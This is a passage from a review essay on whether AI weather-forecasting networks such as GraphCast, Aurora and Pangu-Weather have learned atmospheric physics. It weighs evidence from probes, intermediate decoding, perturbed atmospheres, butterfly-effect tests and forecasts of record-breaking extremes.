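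Cheon's intervention on SONNY's heatwave feature has similar strengths and weaknesses. Adding the feature's direction to the latent state on five hot days in June 2019 warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.4°C on average, and by more than 3°C in parts of France and Spain. The height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface also changed, as it does in a real heatwave. But Cheon intervened in the last full-width block, close to the output, where a direction that raises temperature is not very surprising. Cheon also reported no comparison with other directions. The intervention shows that this part of the latent state affects the forecast, so it still belongs to the second grade of evidence, but it is a less informative example.

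### Features that belong to the grid

MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that follow GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. The mesh combines coarse and fine networks of nodes, so some nodes have long-range connections and others only short ones. These grid-locked features are active on patterns of nodes that reflect this construction. They left open whether such features help or harm the model.

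Gu and Last tested whether features follow the weather or stay fixed to the grid by rotating the weather around the globe, for example by 90 degrees of longitude. A storm feature should move with the weather, while a grid-locked one stays on the same nodes. When they removed one grid-locked feature, the global error in the two-day forecast of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, rose by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature with a similarly large, fixed footprint over land made almost no difference, and removing a vorticity feature affected the forecast mainly near storms. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects.

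So a feature can be important to the forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere. The role of this particular feature is unclear. Gu and Last suggest that it might help carry information between regions, but a first test did not support that. If its activation hardly varies, later blocks may simply have adapted to it during training, and removing it would disrupt them as removing any constant might.

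Either way, the result is awkward for the compression argument, because GraphCast seems to use some of its capacity on the layout of its own mesh despite having very few parameters for its data. Changing the forecast by intervening on a feature is also not by itself evidence of internalised physics. Separate evidence must show that the feature corresponds to something physical.

### Probes for quantities the model receives

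In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (2025), Richards and Balan tested whether linear probes could tell from the output of Aurora's encoder if a location is land or sea, if it is extremely hot, and if the air is unstable enough for thunderstorms. They used ten time steps from July 2024. For heat, they trained separate probes for temperatures above the 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles in Europe.

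The probe for land and sea was right 99.9% of the time. *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora’s Encoder* (2026), a later abstract by the same researchers, adds that most of the errors were at coastlines, which makes sense because one of Aurora's patches can contain both land and sea. However, the encoder receives a map of land and sea as an input, so the probe shows only that the encoder kept this information.

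The other results are below. I calculated the share of positive cases from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Event | Share of cases | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat above the 75th percentile | 50% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Heat above the 90th percentile | 19% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Heat above the 95th percentile | 10% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Heat above the 99th percentile | 3% | 99.0% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
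| Unstable air | 33% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Very unstable air | 5% | 99.3% | 93.6% | 92.1% |

Recall is more useful than accuracy here. As the events become rarer, recall falls from 95.1% to 79.5%, so the probe misses about a fifth of the most extreme cases. Accuracy rises, but this is misleading because a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 97% of the time for the most extreme heat.

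Richards and Balan take this as a sign that Aurora's encoder represents rare extremes poorly. They may be right, but the low scores could also come from the probe. A linear probe trained on few positive examples tends to predict too few positives, even when the information is there. Temperature is an input, and Aurora's first latent state is nearly as large as its two input states combined, so it would be surprising if the encoder had discarded which places were hot. Comparing these scores with those of the same probes on the raw inputs, or on an untrained encoder, would help show which explanation is right.

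The instability probe is a little more interesting because Aurora does not receive the instability index itself. Forecasters calculate the index by adding and subtracting temperatures and dew points at three heights, and the dew point is a nonlinear function of temperature and humidity. But Aurora receives all the data needed for this calculation, and a linear probe can do the adding and subtracting, so this probe, like the others, reaches the first grade at most.

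Richards and Balan go further when they write that Aurora "heavily relies" on the land–sea distinction. They base this partly on a 98% correlation between two outputs of the probe, a score and a probability. The probe calculates the probability from the score, so the correlation cannot show what Aurora relies on. Testing that would require removing the land–sea direction from the latent state and checking whether the forecast got worse.

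*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* comes closer to testing whether a model uses the structure it encodes. It traced Aurora's latent state over Europe during the Great Storm of 1987 back to the inputs that contributed most to it, which lay mainly in the storm and along its fronts. Masking the 1% of input pixels that contributed most changed the pressure forecast 3.3 times as much as masking random pixels. This is decent evidence that the forecast depended on the storm, but it comes from one storm, and the comparison with random pixels may overstate the effect. The chosen pixels are clustered, and a network can probably fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels more easily than one large hole.

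The evidence for humidity in GraphCast is similar to that for temperature in Aurora. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) found the direction in which GraphCast's latent states over the Sahel varied most. When they mapped this direction globally, it closely resembled a map of humidity. But humidity is both an input and an output of GraphCast, and they looked at the last block, just before the decoder has to produce it. Some match is almost bound to exist there, although it is useful to know that the pattern is so prominent. They describe the result as preliminary.

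### Decoding a forecast before it is finished

A probe tests only for features the researcher has chosen. Beylich and colleagues instead used intermediate decoding, which runs a model's intermediate latent states through its own decoder to produce complete weather maps. They applied it to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. ArchesWeather works on a coarser grid, predicts 24 hours ahead in one step, and took roughly a hundredth as much computation to train as either of the others.

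Feeding an intermediate state straight into the decoder works badly. The decoder has learned to read the final state, and earlier states may store the same information in different combinations of numbers. Beylich and colleagues therefore trained a translator for each depth:

(estimated final state) = W × (intermediate state) + b.

W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets, and both are the same everywhere on the globe. The translators were fitted on forecasts for 2020 to reproduce the model's final latent state as closely as possible. Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution internally, so some of their states needed two or three translators in a row.

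To score the decoded maps, they used the ratio

(mean squared error of the decoded forecast) / (mean squared error of persistence),

where persistence is the forecast that the weather will not change. A ratio of 1 means that the model has achieved nothing yet.

The models achieve a surprising amount before any processing block has run. With only the encoder, a translator and the decoder, the error for most variables fell to about 30–70% of persistence in GraphCast, 50–85% in Aurora and 60–80% in ArchesWeather. No single processing block reduced the error as much. The change in near-surface temperature predicted at this stage had a correlation of 0.94 with the full model's prediction in GraphCast, but only about 0.45 in the other two models, perhaps because GraphCast receives incoming sunlight as an explicit input.

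At this stage the mesh nodes have not exchanged any information, so each forecast uses only nearby weather. Beylich and colleagues suggest that nearby weather is enough because the models receive two time steps, from which they can estimate how patterns are moving. My own calculation supports this. Extending the latest change by another six hours gives the forecast 2x(t) − x(t−Δt). For a smooth wave that moves a twelfth of its wavelength in six hours, the squared error of this forecast is 4 sin²(15°), or about 27%, of the squared error of persistence. This simple rule can therefore match GraphCast's encoder and decoder on their best variables, at least for slow, regular waves.

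The translator also accounts for some of the gain. For GraphCast it has about 263,000 fitted parameters, and Beylich and colleagues trained it to imitate the state from which the model makes its final forecast, so the translator may have learned to do some forecasting itself. The result shows that a linear map can read a good first forecast out of the encoded state, but not that the encoder had already made that forecast. Fitting a translator to an untrained encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the raw input.

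After that, the error fell with almost every block. Different variables improved at different depths, in a similar order in all three models. Estimates of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface were good in the early blocks, while humidity estimates improved most towards the last blocks.

The early blocks also made broad corrections and the later ones finer adjustments. Beylich and colleagues measured the average wavenumber of each block's correction, roughly the number of waves that would fit around the globe. In GraphCast, it rose from 13 to 71 for the 500-hectopascal height, so the wavelength fell from about 3,100 kilometres to about 560. The same progression appeared in Aurora and ArchesWeather, with some jumps where those models change resolution.

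Beylich and colleagues give a simpler explanation for this order than physical reasoning. Most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest. A network that only interpolated statistically would also reduce its error fastest this way, so the order in which a model builds its forecast doesn't help much in deciding whether it interpolates or uses physics.

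### Balance between wind and pressure

Beylich and colleagues also tested whether the half-finished forecasts were physically consistent. Away from the equator, large-scale wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure because the pressure force and the Coriolis force nearly cancel, which is called geostrophic balance. The team calculated the wind that would satisfy this balance exactly, then divided the size of the remaining wind by the size of the balanced wind, so a ratio of zero means perfect balance.

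For patterns larger than about 1,000 kilometres from crest to trough, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the start in GraphCast and Aurora. ArchesWeather began at 0.3 and reached 0.2 in its last stage. For smaller patterns, the ratio fell by about 30% as more blocks ran. The finished forecasts were about as balanced as ERA5 after Beylich and colleagues smoothed it to the same level of detail.

The early balance is less impressive for GraphCast and ArchesWeather than for Aurora. GraphCast and ArchesWeather predict a change and add it to the latest weather state, which comes from ERA5 and is already balanced. The change over six hours is small relative to that state, so even a poor prediction would leave the total close to balance. Aurora predicts the whole state directly, so its decoder has to produce the balance, although the encoder and skip connections give it much information about the balanced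 input.

The improvement at small scales is better evidence, since the blocks must be adjusting wind and pressure in coordination. But averages of real weather are also balanced, so a network could pass the test by learning which winds usually accompany which pressures, without representing the forces that cause them. The result therefore reaches the first grade, meaning that a relationship between wind and pressure can be read from the intermediate states. Finding out whether the models have learned how the forces act requires testing them on an atmosphere where the usual patterns are not a sufficient guide.

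## Weather models given altered or artificial atmospheres

A researcher can lower the pressure in one part of a weather model's input without adding matching wind. Outside the tropics, large-scale weather is hardly ever in this state. A network that has learned how pressure accelerates air should still forecast what happens next, while one that only interpolates among past weather has few similar examples to use.

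These tests compare the network's forecast with theory or with a physics-based model. A network may pass just by interpolating, if each region of the artificial atmosphere is similar enough to its training data. If it fails, it may lack the relevant physics, but the cause could also be a training loss that favours smooth forecasts, or data too coarse to contain the process being tested.

### One disturbance in a steady atmosphere

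Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four tests of this kind on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere of many winters or summers, which is smoother than any real state in the training data. Left alone, the network would turn this average into something else. They therefore calculated how much the network changes the average state a in one step, and subtracted that change from every later step:

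x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(a) − a] + f.

Here N is the network and f is any steady forcing, such as extra heat. If x(t) equals a and f is zero, the right side is also a, so the average atmosphere stays unchanged and anything that develops must come from the disturbance that the researchers add.

Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance in Pangu-Weather to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents this. In the real atmosphere, winds and waves carry the effects of a disturbance outwards at limited speeds. The disturbances in Pangu-Weather also spread gradually from their source in all four tests.

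One test warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1°C per day. After five days, the 500-hectopascal pressure surface had risen slightly over the heated region. By day 20, a chain of highs and lows extended into both hemispheres, with height changes of more than 100 metres. The low-level winds near the heating resembled a pattern that theorists had derived decades earlier from much simpler equations. In another test, a dip in the pressure surfaces east of Japan produced a low at sea level within two days, and a train of disturbances reached North America by day four. The same dip in the average summer atmosphere produced much weaker storms, as expected.

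In the third test, described above, Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by 100 metres in one region and changed nothing else. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it was moving at up to 10 metres per second and had begun to turn clockwise, the direction in which the Coriolis force deflects air in the northern hemisphere. After six hours, it was blowing almost along the height contours, and the dip had shrunk to 58 metres. When they moved the low to the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

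This is probably the most convincing of the four results. A network that replaced the unfamiliar state with the nearest familiar one would produce a balanced wind straight away, and a partial correction would produce a weaker balanced wind. Neither would make the air flow inwards and then turn. Pangu-Weather also has separate networks for steps of one, three and six hours, so the sequence seems to combine the responses of three networks that learned the adjustment independently.

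The last test placed weak low-pressure systems over the subtropical Atlantic in summer. Lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. This threshold is informative because a linear rule, under which doubling the initial disturbance doubles the response, cannot produce one. With all the water vapour removed, a low that had become a hurricane died away. This result is weaker evidence of physics, because hurricanes in the training data always form in moist air, so a learned association between moisture and growth would be enough to produce it.

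Hakim and Masanam compared these results with theory and earlier studies, but did not run a physics-based model on the same states. The network therefore passed only a rough check of the shape, speed and direction of its responses. A network with moderately wrong wave speeds or growth rates might have passed too.

### Tracing a storm back to its causes

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared SFNO, the network design used in FourCastNet V2, more directly with a physics-based model. They calculated which small changes to the atmosphere would have most changed the winds 36 hours later in Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010.

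Their measure of the storm's strength was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay,

KE = (1/2N) Σ (u² + v²),

where u and v are the west–east and south–north winds at each of N grid points. During training, a computer works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same procedure can work out how KE would change if each input changed slightly. For comparison, the researchers used results from an adjoint model, which traces small changes backwards through a simplified version of a physics-based model's equations.

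The two methods gave very similar maps. In both, the storm depended strongly on a narrow filament of moist air within an atmospheric river, and the sensitivity to south–north wind formed an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. The network's sensitive regions also lay further west for longer forecasts, which makes sense because the prevailing winds carry weather eastwards.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then used these maps to make small changes to the starting state, about as large as the usual errors in measuring it. The storm's kinetic energy rose by up to 70 m²/s², and fell by a similar amount when they reversed the changes. When they moved the same changes 20 degrees west, the forecast hardly responded. The network's forecast therefore depends on the right variables in roughly the right places, which meets the second grade of internalisation. The experiment is a weaker test of how the network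 handles unfamiliar conditions, because the altered states remained close to a real storm in the training data.

There were also two mismatches. First, the winds near the surface were sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this link. Second, the network relied very heavily on geopotential, which measures the height of the pressure surfaces. The physics-based model calculates these heights from other variables, including temperature. SFNO receives height and temperature as separate inputs, so it could learn to rely on one and make little use of the other.

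### Inserting correct temperatures

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested the link between temperature and height in Aurora, GraphCast, FourCastNet V2 and Prithvi WxC, a model from IBM and NASA. They ran each model for 30 days from 1 February 2023, long enough for its forecast to stop matching the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the model's temperatures with the correct ones every six hours and left the other variables alone. Halem had helped run a similar experiment on a physics-based model in 1969.

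Each replacement creates an artificial atmosphere with one day's temperatures and another day's winds and pressures. A model that has learned how these variables depend on each other should gradually adjust the winds and pressures to fit the temperatures.

Hydrostatic balance means the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above it. Warm air is less dense than cold air at the same pressure, so the distance between two pressure surfaces increases with the temperature of the air between them. For example, warming the air between the 1,000- and 500-hectopascal surfaces by 1°C pushes them about 20 metres further apart.

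The table compares each model's errors with those of a run in which the researchers inserted nothing. The heights come from four latitudes between 2°N and 60°N.

| Model | Error in 500 hPa height | Error in 500 hPa west–east wind at 2°N |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66–82% smaller | About 52% smaller |
| Prithvi WxC | 41–68% smaller | About 31% smaller |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19–40% smaller | About 6% smaller |
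| GraphCast | 53% larger at 2°N, 162% larger at 14°N, 5% smaller at 40°N, 35% larger at 60°N | 8.5% larger |

Even a perfect model given correct temperatures might not remove the whole error in height, because temperature determines the distance between pressure surfaces, while the height of the 500-hectopascal surface also depends on the pressure at the ground. In Prithvi WxC, correct temperatures reduced the error in surface pressure by only 39%, while correct winds reduced it by 87%. At 40°N, correct winds also reduced the error in 500-hectopascal height by 87%, more than correct temperatures did.

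Other evidence makes it doubtful that GraphCast's result reflects missing physics. MacMillan and Ouellette found that GraphCast largely kept hydrostatic balance when they strengthened or weakened a hurricane inside the network. Its errors were also already growing rapidly by day 40 in the run without insertions. The insertions themselves seem to disrupt GraphCast too. When Diggikar and colleagues replaced the temperatures at all 37 of its levels, the wind near the South Pole eventually reached 1,895 metres per second, several times the speed of sound. The results in the table come from a version in which they did not replace the temperatures at the top 11 levels.

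A better test of whether GraphCast has learned hydrostatic balance would compare the distance between its predicted pressure surfaces with its predicted temperatures. If these agree while the heights are wrong, the network has learned the relationship but has the wrong surface pressure.

The successes also have a simpler explanation. After a month, a free-running model has drifted away from realistic average conditions as well as from the actual weather. Correct temperatures could pull it back towards a normal February or March even if the model has not learned in detail how temperature affects height. Inserting temperatures from the same dates in another year would measure this effect. Each experiment was also run only once, so small differences between models mean little.

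There is a similar doubt about the tropical winds. Temperature affects wind mainly by changing the pressure, and the geostrophic balance that links pressure to wind breaks down near the equator. The 1969 experiment suggested that a history of temperatures could determine the winds there if the temperatures were accurate to about 0.25°C. A study in 2000 with a more detailed physics-based model also found that tropical winds required unrealistically accurate temperatures. Diggikar and colleagues think the gains in Aurora and Prithvi WxC confirm that temperature can determine wind at all latitudes.

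However, when the researchers added typical errors of 0.7–2°C to the inserted temperatures, Prithvi WxC's gain at 2°N only fell from about 31% to 27%. It was much less sensitive to these errors than the physics-based models were. The network may average out the errors, which the researchers drew afresh every six hours, or it may rely on broad statistical associations between temperature and wind. So although the strong tropical response improves the forecast, it is ambiguous evidence of learned dynamics.

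### How fast tiny errors grow

The butterfly effect is a more demanding test because no weather record shows it directly. Every forecast starts with small errors, and errors of the usual size double in about a day. If smaller errors doubled at the same rate, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend the useful forecast by about ten days, and reducing it further could extend the forecast without limit.

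In simulations of the atmosphere, however, very small errors grow much faster. They first change where air rises in individual storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds can be in completely different places. Air flowing out of the clouds and waves in the surrounding air carry the differences outwards. The Earth's rotation then helps organise them into differences between whole weather systems.

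A simple sum shows why this sets a limit. Suppose an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, and half as long for each smaller step. Even an infinitely small error then reaches the largest systems within

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

These numbers are only illustrative, but physics-based simulations give a similar limit of about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather from starting states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect. If the atmosphere behaved this way, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

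In a larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six AI models and a physics-based model called ICON. They ran each model five times from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and measured the spread in the winds as

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where the variance runs over the five forecasts. In the most detailed version of ICON, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora it grew slowly from the start.

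GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM did show faster early growth, but the differences were mostly scattered like noise instead of appearing where it was raining, as they should have. When Selz and Craig ran the same networks on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, the fast growth disappeared for FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM, and the spread shrank by a factor of about five for GraphCast. Graphics processors usually run these networks at lower precision, and the rounding errors can exceed the tiny differences under test. GraphCast's apparent predictability limit of about 15 days, fairly close to ICON's 12 to 13, came largely from these errors, and could easily have been mistaken for learned physics without the runs on ordinary processors.

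Limited resolution alone is unlikely to explain the missing butterfly effect. Selz and Craig also ran ICON with a grid spacing of 80 kilometres, which made its winds about as smooth as those of most AI models, and it still reproduced the effect's main features. NeuralGCM did not produce the effect, even though it solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network only for smaller processes.

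Selz and Craig attribute the failure mainly to the training data. Reanalyses and similar datasets are estimates of the atmosphere, with errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in these experiments, so the data contain no examples of how such small differences grow. A model trained to minimise average error also tends to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which hardly changes when the starting state changes slightly.

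### A fault or a feature

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that AI models forecast so well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. Their explanation is coarse-graining, the omission of small or fast processes from the training data. A network trained on such data can learn how small processes affect large-scale weather on average, without simulating the small errors that would grow and spoil its forecast.

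They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations used as a toy model of the atmosphere, with eight slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on either the slow variables alone or all the variables, with long or short time steps. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long steps forecast well and had no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at the shortest step had a butterfly effect similar to that of the true equations, but their forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times larger.

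All of these networks minimised squared error, so this loss does not prevent a network from learning the butterfly effect when the data are complete. Networks trained on a simulated climate also missed the effect, although their data contained no measurement errors, so errors in reanalyses cannot be the only cause. Those errors could still contribute in models trained on real weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also compared Pangu-Weather's separate networks for different time steps. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, and small errors in them grew slowly. Forecasts from the one-hour network stayed useful for only 2.0 days, and the smallest errors grew much faster.

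This fits their explanation, but the one-hour network also has to run 24 times to forecast one day, which gives its errors more chances to accumulate. In Lorenz 96, shorter steps without the fast variables did not produce a clear butterfly effect, so repetition alone was not enough there. The case for Pangu-Weather is weaker. Its fastest error growth did not necessarily occur near rain, and at the smallest scales the spread became larger than ERA5's variability would allow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that this is not the real butterfly effect.

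They also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. On ERA5, these backward forecasts were useful out to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts. Solving the full equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forwards, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. The success of the backward forecasts is good evidence that networks trained on such data learn a system that is smoother than the real atmosphere and easier to reverse.

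The missing butterfly effect seems to do little harm in everyday forecasting. Forecasts start with errors far larger than those in the butterfly experiments, and Selz and Craig found that errors grew similarly in the AI models and ICON after about two days. But the missing effect is a serious fault if researchers use the AI models to study how predictable the atmosphere is.

The dispute also bears on the first premise of the compression argument, that the data come from a compact law. The full atmosphere obeys known equations, but coarse snapshots taken hours apart follow a different, averaged rule. A network that finds the shortest description of those snapshots would probably leave out the physics of individual clouds, and more compression would not restore it.

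### Wind and pressure in ordinary storms

Physical inconsistencies also appear in forecasts of real weather. Baño-Medina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bonavita in which AI models failed to preserve important atmospheric balances and had a coarser effective resolution than their grids.

Selz and Craig measured the missing detail with kinetic energy spectra, which give the amount of wind energy in features of each size. FourCastNet V2 had too little energy even in features of about 2,000 kilometres, while most of the other AI models fell short somewhere between 1,000 and 500 kilometres. ICON with a 20-kilometre grid, similar to that of most of the AI models, had far more energy at small scales. Grid size therefore cannot explain the whole loss, and smoothing from training to minimise average error probably contributes.

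GenCast supports that explanation. It is a generative model trained to produce many possible forecasts instead of one average, and it kept a realistic amount of energy in features as small as about 300 kilometres. But it had no realistic butterfly effect. When Selz and Craig started it from almost identical states and kept its random input fixed, the forecasts differed by noise that had little to do with rain. An energy spectrum measures how much small-scale structure a forecast contains, but that structure can be in the wrong places or develop in the wrong way.

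Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a test of gradient wind balance, which GraphCast largely maintained in MacMillan and Ouellette's experiments. Tropical cyclones from two AI models looked realistic but departed noticeably from this balance, particularly near their centres. Their inner cores also tended to be too large, especially in stronger storms.

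Averaging alone could cause some of this. The pressure gradient needed to hold air in a tight circle depends on the square of the wind speed. Suppose the wind at a point near the eye is equally likely to be 30 or 50 metres per second. The average speed is 40, which gives a square of 1,600, but the average of the two squares is 1,700. A forecast that averages both wind and pressure would therefore be out of balance by about 6%, even if each possible storm were exactly balanced. A coarse grid could also enlarge the inner core, since points 28 kilometres apart only roughly capture the strongest winds around a small eye. These failures are thus weak evidence that the networks lack the physics of rotating storms.

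The results for a series of Atlantic storms that hit the UK in February 2020 are harder to explain this way. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast the storms' surface winds at least as well as the average of many physics-based forecasts, but their errors in physically related variables were less strongly correlated than those of the average. In a physics-based model, a storm that is too weak will usually also have winds that are too weak, because the same equations produce both. Averaging smooths the physics-based forecast too, so smoothing is unlikely to account for the difference.

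This may be the clearest sign of missing physics in the storm forecasts, although the loss could contribute in another way. Squared error adds up the mistakes in each variable separately, so it does not reward a network for making those mistakes consistent. A network can score well by learning good but only loosely connected rules for wind and pressure.

A model can forecast a storm's strength accurately from low-resolution input. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data. Its input is coarser than that of ordinary global models, yet it predicted cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models with much finer grids. Better training data seem to have made up for the missing detail. But a model can predict a storm's strongest wind correctly even if the winds it predicts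 around it don't fit the pressure, so this result does not test whether the model has learned the balance between wind and pressure.

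## Forecasts of weather beyond the training record

The equations of atmospheric motion still apply when weather breaks a historical record, so a physics-based model that forecasts 41°C for a town that has never passed 40°C solves the same equations as on any other day. A neural network learns from past weather, and the relationships it learns may not hold beyond the most extreme cases in its training data. Unprecedented weather is therefore a natural test of the most demanding grade of internalisation, which requires the structure to hold beyond the training range.

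An event can break a local record and still lie well within the global range of a network's training data. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but global training data already included such temperatures from many other countries.

### Cyclones withheld from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled what the network had seen. They chose the original version of FourCastNet, which is cheap enough to train many times, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

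- the full data;
- the data without any moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals somewhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- a control set of the same reduced size that keeps all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

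They trained five networks on each version and tested them on the 20 cyclones of 2018 to 2023 that they call Category 5, meaning those whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. Each forecast ran from 51 slightly different starting states.

The networks trained on the full data and those trained on the control set forecast the storms' deepening fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

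The control set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The other networks succeeded, so the starting states held enough information to forecast the intensification. Smoothing from the training loss cannot explain the difference either, because all the networks were trained with the same loss. Yet the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the rest on global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones, so the usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the failure.

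This is direct evidence against the compression argument's conclusion, at least for FourCastNet. The reduced data still contained many deep lows outside the tropics, and air obeys the same equations in those storms as in tropical cyclones. A network that had stored the equations once could have applied them to both. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the storms' different dynamics. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive the lows outside the tropics, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show individual storm clouds, so the best forecasting rule on that grid may also differ between the two kinds of storm.

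The networks did better when strong cyclones were removed from only one ocean. Those trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong cyclones from elsewhere, forecast intensification for all 13 western Pacific storms, and for 3 of them did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better than those trained without any strong cyclones. FourCastNet learned something about strong cyclones that carried over between oceans, even though its inputs implicitly reveal location and it could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

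Sun and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training to keep long forecasts stable, which may have made extrapolation harder. A network trained this way has to estimate the clean state behind a noisy one, which favours states that were common in training. It may therefore treat an unusually deep storm partly as noise. Sun and colleagues did not report results from training without the noise, so the size of this effect is unknown.

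They also checked gradient wind balance, a relation between wind and pressure that GraphCast largely maintained when MacMillan and Ouellette altered a hurricane inside the model. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, even when the network was trained on the full data. Including strong storms in the training data improved the forecasts, but the networks that could forecast Category 5 storms were no more consistent with this balance than those that could not.

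### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024 a storm brought 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, to Dubai Airport (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested GraphCast and FuXi, another AI weather model, on this storm. The ERA5 rainfall it used, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide, peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm.

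GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead, so its forecasts were not limited to the local record. FuXi got the timing and location right, but its peak was only about 25 mm at five days.

A network could achieve this by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by applying what it learned from equally strong storms of the same kind in other places, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They found many such storms between 20°N and 50°N in the training data, with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm. The northward flow of moisture into Dubai was also unprecedented there but not in the wider region.

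Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast succeeded by translocation. To support this, they calculated how much small changes in the input at each place would affect the next six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. The forecast depended mainly on nearby conditions, but those from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence.

Translocation is the more likely explanation, but that map adds little support for it. The map shows which parts of today's weather affect today's forecast for Dubai, not which past storms shaped the network's weights. GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, so training on a storm in Florida could improve its forecasts of rain in Dubai even if every forecast used only local weather. A direct test would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, but Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive.

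Sun and colleagues base their case against extrapolation on the five heaviest rainfalls of the same type from 2020 to 2023. Each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours but less than the training maximum of 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. They argue that if GraphCast underestimates rain even within its training range, it is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it.

FuXi's forecasts of the Dubai storm suggest that such errors can have a cause other than rarity. One day ahead, FuXi predicted 44 mm, well above the old local maximum. Its five-day forecast was much lower, and rarity cannot explain the difference because both forecasts were of the same storm. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to smoothing, which is more severe in FuXi's longer forecasts.

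### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms can be unrepresentative, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined records across the globe. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, which defined local heat, cold and wind records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. It then compared how well GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the physics-based HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicted later weather that broke those records.

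The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when the margin was larger. In AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that such models tend to stay within values already observed, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Physics-based models have no such limit in principle.

If this explanation is right, the networks have learned patterns that stop working outside the range of their training data. However, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the dynamics could show the same behaviour.

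### Why a perfect forecaster underestimates records

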